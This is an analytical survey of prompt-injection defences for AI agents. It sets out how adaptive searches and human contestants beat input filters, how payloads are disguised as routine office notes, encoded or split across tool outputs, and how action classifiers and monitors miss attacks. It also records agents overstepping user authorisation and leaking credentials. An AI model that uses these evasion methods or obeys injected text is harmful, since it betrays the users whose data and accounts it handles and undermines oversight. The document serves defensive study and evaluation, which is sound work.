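In a paper released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested how much this kind of search helps. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, among them DataSentinel, MELON and four stand-alone filters. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

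The attacks came from four families, all of which propose some texts, score the results and use the best to propose more. Gradient attacks use a model's internals to choose which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks, and search has a language model rewrite the most promising ones. In the fourth family, more than 500 people wrote attacks in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers ran only the attacks they expected to work on each defence. They did not test designs that plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

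They tested the four filters with an automated search and with human attackers. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of earlier attempts with their results and wrote eight new versions at a time. A second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would have made the search little better than random guessing. The program also kept a pool of attempts that varied in length and content, so that it didn't settle on one idea too early. Against the filters, it also received the detector's score and whether the detector had flagged the attempt. It could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

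The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is one of AgentDojo's standard templates. The last column is the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Filter | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
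| Prompt Guard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google, and the other three are fine-tuned encoders. PIGuard appeared to block the fixed attack completely, but the search got past it in 71% of scenarios. Prompt Guard made little difference even to the fixed attack. Meta had reported a much larger effect for its detector on AgentDojo, perhaps partly because the two tests used different agents.

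The filters made the attacker's job only slightly harder. The typical successful search took 13 queries without a filter and 21 to 46 with one, and a program can make 46 queries quickly.

Although PIGuard had a better result, the share of completed tasks fell by almost half with both PIGuard and Protect AI, which fits the many false alarms that Liu found for both. Nasr and colleagues cite this table as evidence that filters have more false alarms than other defences, but it shows completed tasks, not a false-positive rate. They doubt that the filters would still show their small signs of resistance at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate. Protect AI also flagged some of the secrets that attackers were trying to steal as injections and removed them, so the researchers dropped those tasks from its results.

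A filter can matter more when the agent itself is hard to hijack. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time without a filter, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Prompt Guard made no difference, and the rate with Protect AI was slightly higher, at 81%, perhaps because of the dropped tasks. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

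The human contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but weren't told whether a defence was running. They produced hundreds of successful injections against the filters. On 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, across several defences, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The human result pools many people's attempts, whereas the search result comes from a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best scored 75% and the other two scored lower than the search.

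The contest's success rates are a poor measure of how well the filters work. For five of six agents, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard 2 running than without it, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Prompt Guard 2 probably doesn't make agents easier to hijack. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people kept shortening and resubmitting attacks that already worked, and different people may have entered each challenge.

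### Attacks that look like office notes

Many of the successful texts resembled the notes that organisers and administrators attach to events and files. They presented the attacker's request as a routine step, such as one that company policy requires before a meeting can be moved. Detectors such as Prompt Guard 2 look for signs of an attempt to override the user, and these texts often had none.

A detector trained to flag such notes could also flag the ones that real companies write. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a detector that lacks the context can't catch these attacks without a large rise in false alarms. This is a practical consequence of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, in which a true statement of approval can be identical to a false one. The search did not use that argument but still produced plausible business reasons, presumably because they lowered the detector's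 score and still persuaded the agent. McCauley and Schulz reported a related result in 2025, in which one untrusted text misled both a model and the judge protecting it.

Adding more detectors extends the list of conditions:

$$D_1(x) < T_1, \quad D_2(x) < T_2, \quad \ldots, \quad D_m(x) < T_m, \quad A(x) \geq a.$$

Each added filter can rule out some texts, but a polite office note may pass all of them for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks also beat combined filters, don't report success rates for particular combinations, so it isn't clear how much extra effort each filter required from the attacker.

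They still consider filters useful because filters are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. That seems right, since researchers have found that most injections on the open web are crude and copied from templates. For the same reason, a filter's record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how well it would do against someone who has studied it.

### Text the agent can decode and the filter cannot

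In the cases so far, the detector could interpret the text but misclassified it. An attacker can also use text that the agent can interpret and the detector can't. A small encoder makes one pass over perhaps 512 tokens, while an agent may read a hundred times as much, reason about it at length and run code. The agent can follow a message in a language the encoder barely learned, or rebuild one from a list of words in one file and a list of their positions in another. The search program tried encodings, misspellings, look-up tables and several languages without anyone suggesting them.

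A developer could block everything the filter can't interpret, but this would also block a lot of ordinary tool output, such as encoded attachments, identifiers and compressed data. An agent doesn't normally decode a string and obey the result unless something tells it to, and the filter may detect that instruction if it is in plain language.

A developer could close the gap with a detector as capable as the agent, but it would cost about as much to run, and a payload could hijack it as it could any other model used as a judge.

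### A proof about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, formalize this gap in a theorem about harmful prompts. For any varied enough source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of malicious prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. The malicious prompts still make the model produce harmful output.

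The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. To make one, the attacker picks two large primes $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and chooses a number $r$ and a large $t$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Anyone who knows only $n$ has to start from $r$ and square it $t$ times, dividing by $n$ and keeping the remainder each time. As far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The attacker knows $p$ and $q$, so they can reduce the exponent to $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ and calculate $r^e \bmod n$ directly.

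As a small example, let $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Then $n = 77$ and $e = 1024 \bmod 60 = 4$, so the attacker gets the solution, 16, from $2^4$. Everyone else has to square ten times to get 16. If $t$ is large enough, a fast filter can't finish the squaring that a slow model can.

The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful prompt. The encrypted prompt looks like random data, which would be suspicious, so the attacker must hide it in ordinary prose. A language model writes prose by using random numbers to choose among likely words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted prompt, which also look random, so the resulting text reads like an innocent prompt. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the prompt and follows it.

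The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold against slower and more powerful filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing its own key.

The theorem shows that some model exists for which filters fail, not that they must fail for the models people use. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. It searches every prompt for a hidden message and acts on whatever it finds, which no ordinary agent does. The proof also concerns prompts to an untrusted model, not injections in the tool outputs of an honest agent, and it gives no failure rate for any real filter.

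They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract. This history is a good reason to distrust a vendor who claims that a small filter can secure any model. But the theorem doesn't support their broader conclusion, that safety can't come from filters outside a model, for existing agents. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are much better evidence about those agents.

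### What happens after 100 attempts

The earlier estimate for an attacker with 20 payloads used the formula $1 - (1-p)^k$, which assumes that each of $k$ attempts independently has the same probability $p$ of success. Real attempts don't behave like this, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. With a probability $p_i$ for each of $N$ scenarios, the average chance is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k.$$

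Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all of the first half and none of the second, for an overall success rate of about 50%. Applying the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^n to the 5% average would give over 99%.

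The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The model must therefore have been quite safe in some scenarios, but a persistent attacker could still get through in most scenarios.

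Attacks succeed much less often against newer models. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic describes in more detail in its system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark covers 19 tool-use scenarios, with all the attacks in outside content. For Opus 4.7, an attacker succeeded within 100 attempts 6.0% of the time when the model reasoned first and 4.8% when it didn't.

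The attacks were "adaptive" in the sense that expert attackers had refined the texts against various models in an online arena. Gray Swan then picked a set that worked on several of those models. The attackers did not adapt the texts to Opus 4.7 during the test. Anthropic says the benchmark has become less informative because its attacks and scenarios date from earlier models. The figures also don't isolate the effect of an input classifier.

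For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used stronger tests and reported results with and without additional safeguards. The safeguards include probes that read the model's activations, so they are not separated from the agent as an input classifier is. The results still show what an added detection layer can do against repeated attempts. The table gives the results with reasoning turned on.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.8 | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
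| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding, 200 attempts | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Browser, share of attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Browser, at least one success in ten | 62.8% | 3.9% |

In the coding test, the safeguards stopped about 70% of attacks that would have worked on one attempt, but they reduced success over 200 attempts by only about a third. A developer who measured single attempts would overestimate how much protection they give against a patient attacker. In the computer-use test, the safeguards made no significant difference after 200 attempts. (The apparent increase comes from one of 14 test cases, where a single attempt in 200 succeeded.)

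The safeguards did far better in the browser test. In that test, Anthropic attacked Opus 4.8 with texts that professional attackers had earlier developed against Opus 4.7. The attacker in the other two tests could refine its text during the test. That may explain some of the gap, but the settings and the safeguards differ too.

The agent matters at least as much as the safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, resisted all the coding attacks for 200 attempts when it reasoned first, even without safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates on a newer benchmark of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The most robust model from another company had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based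 prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. An attacker who can make only a few attempts on one person will usually fail.

Attackers can target many people at once. If 10,000 agents read a page that has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each one, about ten will follow its instructions. The success rate also depends on how the payload arrives. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out the credentials specified in the prompt in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct injection, so a scan of tool outputs would not have included it.

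### Limits, secrecy, retraining and variety

A defender can make the search harder by limiting the number of attempts. At least half of the successful searches against each filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 21 queries or more, so a cap of ten attempts per sender would have stopped them if the attacker had to practise on the real target. But an attacker can often practise on a private copy of the detector, or on their own account with the same assistant. A cap also works better for email than for web pages, where every visiting agent gives the attacker another attempt. It is still worth having because it removes the easiest form of search and gives the defender time to notice a series of similar messages.

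Hiding the detector's score takes almost no effort and deprives attackers of feedback they could use to refine an injection. The search against the filters received both the score and the flag, so its success rates of 71% to 94% may overstate what an attacker could do without them. Going by Nasr and colleagues' description of the interface, the human contestants apparently saw neither as a separate signal, and they still succeeded. However, they could watch the agent work, which most attackers can't do with a stranger's assistant. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the search's success depends on the score alone.

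Retraining a detector on the attacks that beat it will usually stop those attacks. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension in 8.0% of attacks with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the updated ones. The old safeguards had become almost useless against that attacker, which is a good argument for frequent updates. But the attacker combined techniques already known to work, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how well the new safeguards would hold up against an attack developed to beat them.

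Other attempts to train against known attacks have worked poorly. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported 2% success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, and the search raised this to 96%. MetaSecAlign runs the agent itself, but a detector trained on a fixed set of attacks has the same problem. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers gained meaningful robustness only when researchers generated new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they had generated. DataSentinel was trained in roughly that way and still failed.

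Combining different detectors should leave fewer shared gaps than running several copies of one design, because detectors that did well on one benchmark in Liu's comparison often did badly on another. It should also be harder for an attacker to find an input that evades a mixed set, especially without knowing which detectors are running. But each detector adds false alarms, and an injection worded as a polite office note may still get past them all.

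A check on the agent's permissions differs more because it doesn't read the note at all. Anthropic relies on such limits for this reason, but still scans tool results before they reach the model. These limits also have gaps. In one reported attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's documents to Anthropic's own servers with the attacker's key. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to those servers to work. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials, so an attacker's key no longer works even if Claude follows the file's instructions.

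## What a separated detector cannot see, and how designs give it context

Keeping a detector out of the agent's conversation protects it from false claims made earlier in that conversation. But the detector also loses access to the user's request, the earlier turns and the other tool outputs, and the right label for a text can depend on all three.

### One sentence under two tasks

Suppose an email says "please send the signed lease to the address below". If the user told the agent to give her landlord any paperwork he needs, and the landlord wrote the email, the request is routine. If she only asked which meetings she has on Thursday, the same sentence is an attempt to get a private document.

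A detector that reads only the email gives it the same score both times. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases in which the sentence is hostile. Always flagging it is wrong in a share $1-\pi$ of the cases and never flagging it is wrong in a share $\pi$, so the error rate on this sentence is at least

$$\min(\pi,\, 1-\pi).$$

If the sentence is hostile 30% of the time, a text-only detector mislabels it at least 30% of the time, however good its training data is. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument also applies here, except that the detector lacks information about the user's task rather than about the truth of a claim.

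Legitimate tools cause the same difficulty. *AlignSentinel* gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". The advice is an instruction inside a tool output, and the agent should follow it if the user wants the text revised. If the user had asked for an exact copy of a contract, following the advice would make the copy inaccurate.

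The user's latest message may not be enough for a detector to label an input correctly. A user could say in the morning that Dana is handling the lease and may ask for any document, then write "deal with my new mail" in the afternoon. A detector that receives only the afternoon message would flag Dana's request. It could also pass a request it should flag, if the user said earlier that nothing about the lease should leave the company.

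### Payloads split across several outputs

An attacker who can write in two places can put half of a payload in each. For instance, a shared document could define "the usual closing step" as emailing a file to a certain address, and a calendar event could later ask for the usual closing step. With tool outputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, a detector that scores each one separately passes all of them if

$$\max_i D(x_i) < T,$$

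even if the joined text would score above the threshold. The agent reads the joined text. Chennabasappa and colleagues mention attacks hidden in tool responses that look harmless in isolation, and say that such attacks only become visible as a change in the agent's behaviour.

The detector could rescan the whole history whenever a new output arrives, but the total number of tokens it processes would then grow quadratically with the number of outputs. If each of $n$ outputs has $L$ tokens, the detector processes $Ln(n+1)/2$ tokens, compared with $Ln$ if it scans each output once. For 20 outputs of 1,000 tokens each, that is 210,000 tokens instead of 20,000. An encoder with a 512-token limit would also have to split the joined text into segments, so two fragments several thousand tokens apart would never be in the same segment.

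It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. The attacks in Liu's comparison were complete instructions, so his detection rates don't cover split payloads.

### Passing in trusted text

One remedy is to give the detector the user's messages, and optionally the developer's instructions, along with the tool output. The agent's replies and earlier tool outputs should be left out, because an attacker may have influenced them.

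Liu's two judges were given the user's request and one tool output. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks at 1% FPR. At the default threshold, they would have blocked 9.0% and 9.6% of harmless τ-bench tasks. We can't tell from these results how much the request helped, because Liu used a single prompt that included it. The judges were also much larger than the dedicated detectors, which could account for some of their success. A cleaner test would run the same judge with and without the request.

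Liu did make that comparison for Sheltron, the small classifier whose false alarms rose when he gave it the user's request. The table also shows the effect on blocked tasks and detection.

| Measure | Without the request | With the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FPR on τ-bench, default threshold | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| Harmless τ-bench tasks blocked | 6.7% | 85.0% |
| τ-bench attacks caught at 1% FPR | 95.2% | 65.4% |
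| Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | 28.9% | 47.4% |
| BIPIA attacks caught at 1% FPR | 57.2% | 8.0% |

Sheltron's makers don't document this use. A request like "cancel my order" is itself an instruction, so Sheltron might be reacting partly to the user's own words, though nobody has tested that. The result is weak evidence about classifiers trained to use the request, but it does show that developers can't assume a detector will handle added context well just because the software accepts it. The detector would have to be trained on requests paired with tool outputs, preferably including some outputs whose label changes with the request.

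User messages can also be unsafe, because people paste text from websites into their prompts and the detector would treat any payload in that text as trusted. A judge that receives the request along with only one tool output still can't reassemble a payload split across several outputs.

### Claude Code's auto mode

A checker can examine what the agent is about to do instead of examining the payload. Even if the attacker split the payload into many pieces, the harm usually comes from a single action, such as sending the lease.

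Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies this idea in its auto mode, where a program decides whether to approve commands and file changes. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention to them. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans on 14 August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

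Auto mode has an input layer and an action layer. At the input layer, a probe scans every tool result, including files, web pages and shell output, before it enters the agent's context. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and stick to what the user asked for.

The action layer starts with fixed rules. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without further checks, and so do edits to files inside the project. Anthropic exempts these edits because the user can review them through version control. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, go to an action classifier. The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the post) that decides whether to allow each action.

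The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program strips out tool outputs because hostile text enters through them, and Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs them. If a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to, the classifier can tell that the user never asked for this without reading the file. The program also strips out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that, for example, the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

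When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it became worse at catching dangerous actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested, so it needs the user's messages too.

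The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reads the same transcript and writes out its reasoning before deciding. The table gives Anthropic's results.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
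| Synthetic data-theft attempts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% is the miss rate for overeager actions, not injections. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by deleting remote branches when asked to clean up old ones. The figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the history of a shared repository.

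The data-theft test is closer to what an injection might cause, and the classifier wouldn't have read the payload in either case. But an attacker can choose an action that resembles the user's task, and the 5.7% may not apply to those. The chance of a successful attack is

$$P(\text{agent proposes the action}) \times P(\text{classifier allows it} \mid \text{agent proposes it}),$$

and the attacker will look for an action that makes the second factor large. Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is much harder than getting past either alone, which is plausible, but its post gives no figure for the two together.

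False alarms do less harm here than they do for an input detector that discards the tool output. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that sends 100 harmless actions to the classifier has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. When this happens, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which can try a safer method, instead of ending the session. It stops for human input after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. This limit also prevents a hijacked agent from retrying until something gets through.

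In August, the outside researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an injection had run an attacker's code in up to 80% of a small number of attempts. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*. By contrast, an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned had found a success rate of 0.00% across 72 scenarios with ten runs each. Even if an attacker picked scenarios at random, no successes in 72 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% of scenarios, and a researcher who develops an attack for one product is not picking at random.

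### Lost provenance

Stripping out tool outputs also removes the evidence of where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injections.

The missing source can matter for injections too. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier, and an attacker sends a false invoice with a different account number. The agent proposes the expected kind of payment, but to an account the user never named. A classifier that receives only the request and the payment would receive the same input if the invoice were genuine, so it must either block honest payments or allow fraudulent ones. An input detector without the user's request can read the invoice but has no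 information about what the agent will do with it.

A developer could give the classifier some of this information without passing it the attacker's text. The program could record which tool returned the account number, and an ordinary rule could compare the number with the supplier's saved details. The classifier would then receive a fixed label such as "does not match saved account". This works only for values that the developer has thought to track.

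Tool calls can also carry untrusted text. A hijacked agent might write a script with a comment claiming that the user had approved the script. Anthropic removes the descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls, but the classifier has to read the script to judge what it does. A check on actions is therefore not always fully isolated from the attacker's words, though it is much less exposed to them than an input detector is.

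Claude Code can also pass part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that treats the first agent's instruction as its user's request. If an injection had hijacked the first agent, everything it delegated would look authorised to a classifier that saw only the subagent's transcript. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the real user's messages are still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read hijacked it. This second check covers everything the subagent did but can only add a warning to the results.

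### Chrome's critic and LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck

Google's Chrome browser separates its checker from web content in a similar way. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. After the main model plans an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a web page can't reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model, but notes that its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject actions.

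If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the main model, which plans again and can return control to the user after repeated failures. How well the critic is isolated depends on what the metadata contains. A button's label, for example, would help the critic judge a click, but the page's owner wrote it.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. A gating function that, like the critic, never sees untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent can only read some of these sites and can both read and act on others. The first version tracked only the second group. Chrome also restricts model-generated web addresses to known public ones, because an agent can leak private data by putting it in an address. These limits partly make up for the critic's missing context because they can block a transfer to an unrelated site even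 if the critic approves it.

Chrome also has an input classifier, which checks every page while the main model is working on it. If the classifier flags a page as an attempt to manipulate the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker gives no error rates for the classifier or the critic.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, gives its checker more context. The checker is a language model that receives the user's goal, the latest action and a record of the agent's earlier steps, including its written reasoning, but it doesn't receive tool outputs directly. Chennabasappa and colleagues include the reasoning because agents often state why they are doing something, for instance that they are transferring money because a website told them to. Anthropic, by contrast, removes the agent's reasoning because it might mislead the classifier.

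One of Meta's examples illustrates both views. A user wanted to buy Halloween supplies. A tool output then included a sentence, written as though by the user, asking to start over and list some saved apartments. The agent's reasoning stated that the user had changed their request, and the agent went on to look up the apartments. AlignmentCheck flagged the action with each of the models shown, because apartments had nothing to do with the shopping. The reasoning did make it clear what the agent was doing, but it also repeated the attacker's false claim as a fact. A checker that believed it would have approved the action. (The smallest model shown, with one billion parameters, flagged the right action for the wrong reason, complaining about a search for products.)

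Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that a payload could manipulate the checker as well as the agent. To reduce this risk, they withhold tool outputs from the checker and suggest scanning its input with Prompt Guard 2. The scan might catch a stock phrase, but a payload the agent has restated in its own words is unlikely to contain one.

The table compares the three checkers.

| Checker | Knows the user's goal | Reads the agent's reasoning | Reads tool outputs | Reported results |
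| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode's action classifier | Yes | No | No | 0.4% of real actions wrongly blocked; 5.7% of synthetic data theft missed |
| User Alignment Critic | Yes | No, only metadata about the action | No unfiltered web content | None |
| AlignmentCheck | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Attack success on AgentDojo cut from 17.6% to 2.9% |

AlignmentCheck's result comes from recorded AgentDojo sessions, with Llama 4 Maverick as the checker. The check reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, a relative drop of about a tenth. Smaller models did much worse because they blocked many harmless actions. On Meta's own set of 300 benign and 300 malicious scenarios, Maverick caught over 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%.

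Running Prompt Guard 2 alongside AlignmentCheck lowered the attack success rate to 1.75%. Alone, Prompt Guard 2 failed to stop 43% of the attacks that succeeded without either defense, and AlignmentCheck failed to stop 16%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss about 7% of these attacks, for an attack success rate of about 1.2%. The actual rate is somewhat higher, so they seem to miss the same attacks more often than chance would predict, even though Prompt Guard 2 checks incoming text and AlignmentCheck checks what the agent does with it.

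These tests don't settle whether a checker should read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic added the reasoning and the tool outputs together, so either could have caused the drop it found. It also measured that drop on overeager actions. Meta's AgentDojo sessions were recorded without AlignmentCheck, so no attacker had tried to make the agent write reasoning that would persuade the checker. Leaving the reasoning out seems safer against an attacker who knows about the check.

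AlignmentCheck's default prompt also tells the model to approve an action when in doubt, and to accept actions related to the user's goal even if they don't directly serve it. These instructions prevent false alarms on ordinary intermediate steps, but they would probably also let through an attack that changes only the amount of a payment the user requested.

### Reading a model's activations

A third approach measures what happens inside a model as it reads the text. If the model has the user's request and the whole conversation in its context, the detector can use that context without receiving it as a separate input.

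*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) does this for agents with a narrow purpose, such as a cooking assistant told to refuse questions on other subjects. (Junhui Wang is not the Wang who developed AgentWatcher.) The paper starts from the observation that an attacked model sometimes remarks on its rules while breaking them. In one case, the cooking assistant accepted an attacker's claim that its restrictions had ended and gave a reason to recycle, but noted that recycling was outside its original scope.

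To measure this awareness, they collect 30 pairs of requests, each with one request that breaks the agent's rules, $x_i^+$, and one that doesn't, $x_i^-$. They run them through the agent's model and record its activations at the last token. Let $h_l(x)$ be the list of activations at layer $l$. The average difference between the two kinds of request is

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_l(x_i^+) - h_l(x_i^-)\right),$$

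and the score of a new request is how far its activations extend in that direction:

$$s_l(x) = \frac{h_l(x) \cdot v_l}{\|v_l\|}.$$

For example, if a layer had only two activations, with $v_l = (3, 4)$ and $h_l(x) = (2, 1)$, the score would be $(6 + 4)/5 = 2$. PVDetector combines the scores from the layers that separate the two kinds of request best and flags the new request if the total is above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using benign requests and needs no examples of attacks.

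Attacks lowered the scores of forbidden requests, but not to the level of harmless ones. On the cooking assistant, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of each kind of attack and flagged between 0.34% and 2.68% of benign requests, depending on the model. Prompt Guard 2 flagged no benign requests but missed over 90% of attacks that make the original task appear finished. PVDetector took about 0.11 seconds per request, roughly twice as long as Prompt Guard 2, but needed no additional model.

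Wang and colleagues selected test requests in a way that made detection easier. They kept only benign requests that the agent had accepted, and built the attacks from forbidden requests that it had refused when no attack was present. This excluded borderline requests, on which the model was uncertain. The words most closely associated with the measured direction include "sorry", "unable" and "outside", which suggests that PVDetector partly detects the model's tendency to refuse. The attacks were also direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. A payload in a tool output could conflict with the user's task without breaking any rule in the system prompt, so the results may not carry over to such payloads.

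### Reading a model's attention

AlignSentinel was designed for tool outputs as well as direct attacks. Its training data has three labels instead of two: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text with no instructions. A grammar checker's advice would get the second label when the user wants a revision.

The detector uses attention weights, as AgentWatcher does. For token $i$ of a tool output $x$ and token $j$ of the user's prompt $s$, it collects the weights from every layer and attention head into a list $z_{ij}$. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads gives 1,024 numbers for each pair of tokens. The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages these lists,

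$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|s|} z_{ij},$$

and passes the average to a small classifier. The better version processes each pair with a small neural network before averaging, which preserves more detail. Conflicting instructions tend to draw less attention to the user's prompt than the other two kinds of text do.

The benchmark covers 80 agents, ten in each of eight fields such as shopping and coding. In each field, the developers trained AlignSentinel on eight agents and tested it on the other two. The better version missed an average of 2% to 3% of indirect attacks, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged about 1% of other tool outputs. Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100% of the indirect attacks, depending on the field. AlignSentinel still had few misses or false alarms when it was trained on four fields and tested on the other four. The developers also found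 that it detected attacks better when trained with three labels instead of two, because helpful and hostile instructions can have similar wording and separate labels make the difference easier to learn.

GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so some of AlignSentinel's accuracy may come from recognising GPT-4o's style. But AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, a separate benchmark. The conflicting examples redirect the agent away from the user's task, so they don't test the false invoice, where the user wants the agent to pay. An attention pattern that indicates conflict may be absent when the attacker's text fits the task.

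### Is a detector inside the agent still isolated?

PVDetector reads the agent's own model while that model processes the request, and AlignSentinel uses the attention of the agent's model. Neither detector provides context isolation, which requires a separate computation with no shared conversation history.

When a detector measures the agent's own activations, the attacker's text helps produce those activations, so one payload can affect both the agent and the detector's score. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how each change to the payload would alter both. The payload is also already in the context window by the time the detector produces a score, so the program has to remove it if the detector flags it.

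On the other hand, the agent doesn't write the verdict itself, whereas in a self-check it does. Dong and colleagues' probes shared this separation, and they kept working even when the model went on to obey the payload. The detector also has the agent's reading ability, so it may register an instruction that a small encoder couldn't interpret. PVDetector has a further advantage with split payloads because the activations at the last token depend on everything in the context, whereas AlignSentinel compares one tool output at a time with the user's prompt. Neither paper tests split payloads.

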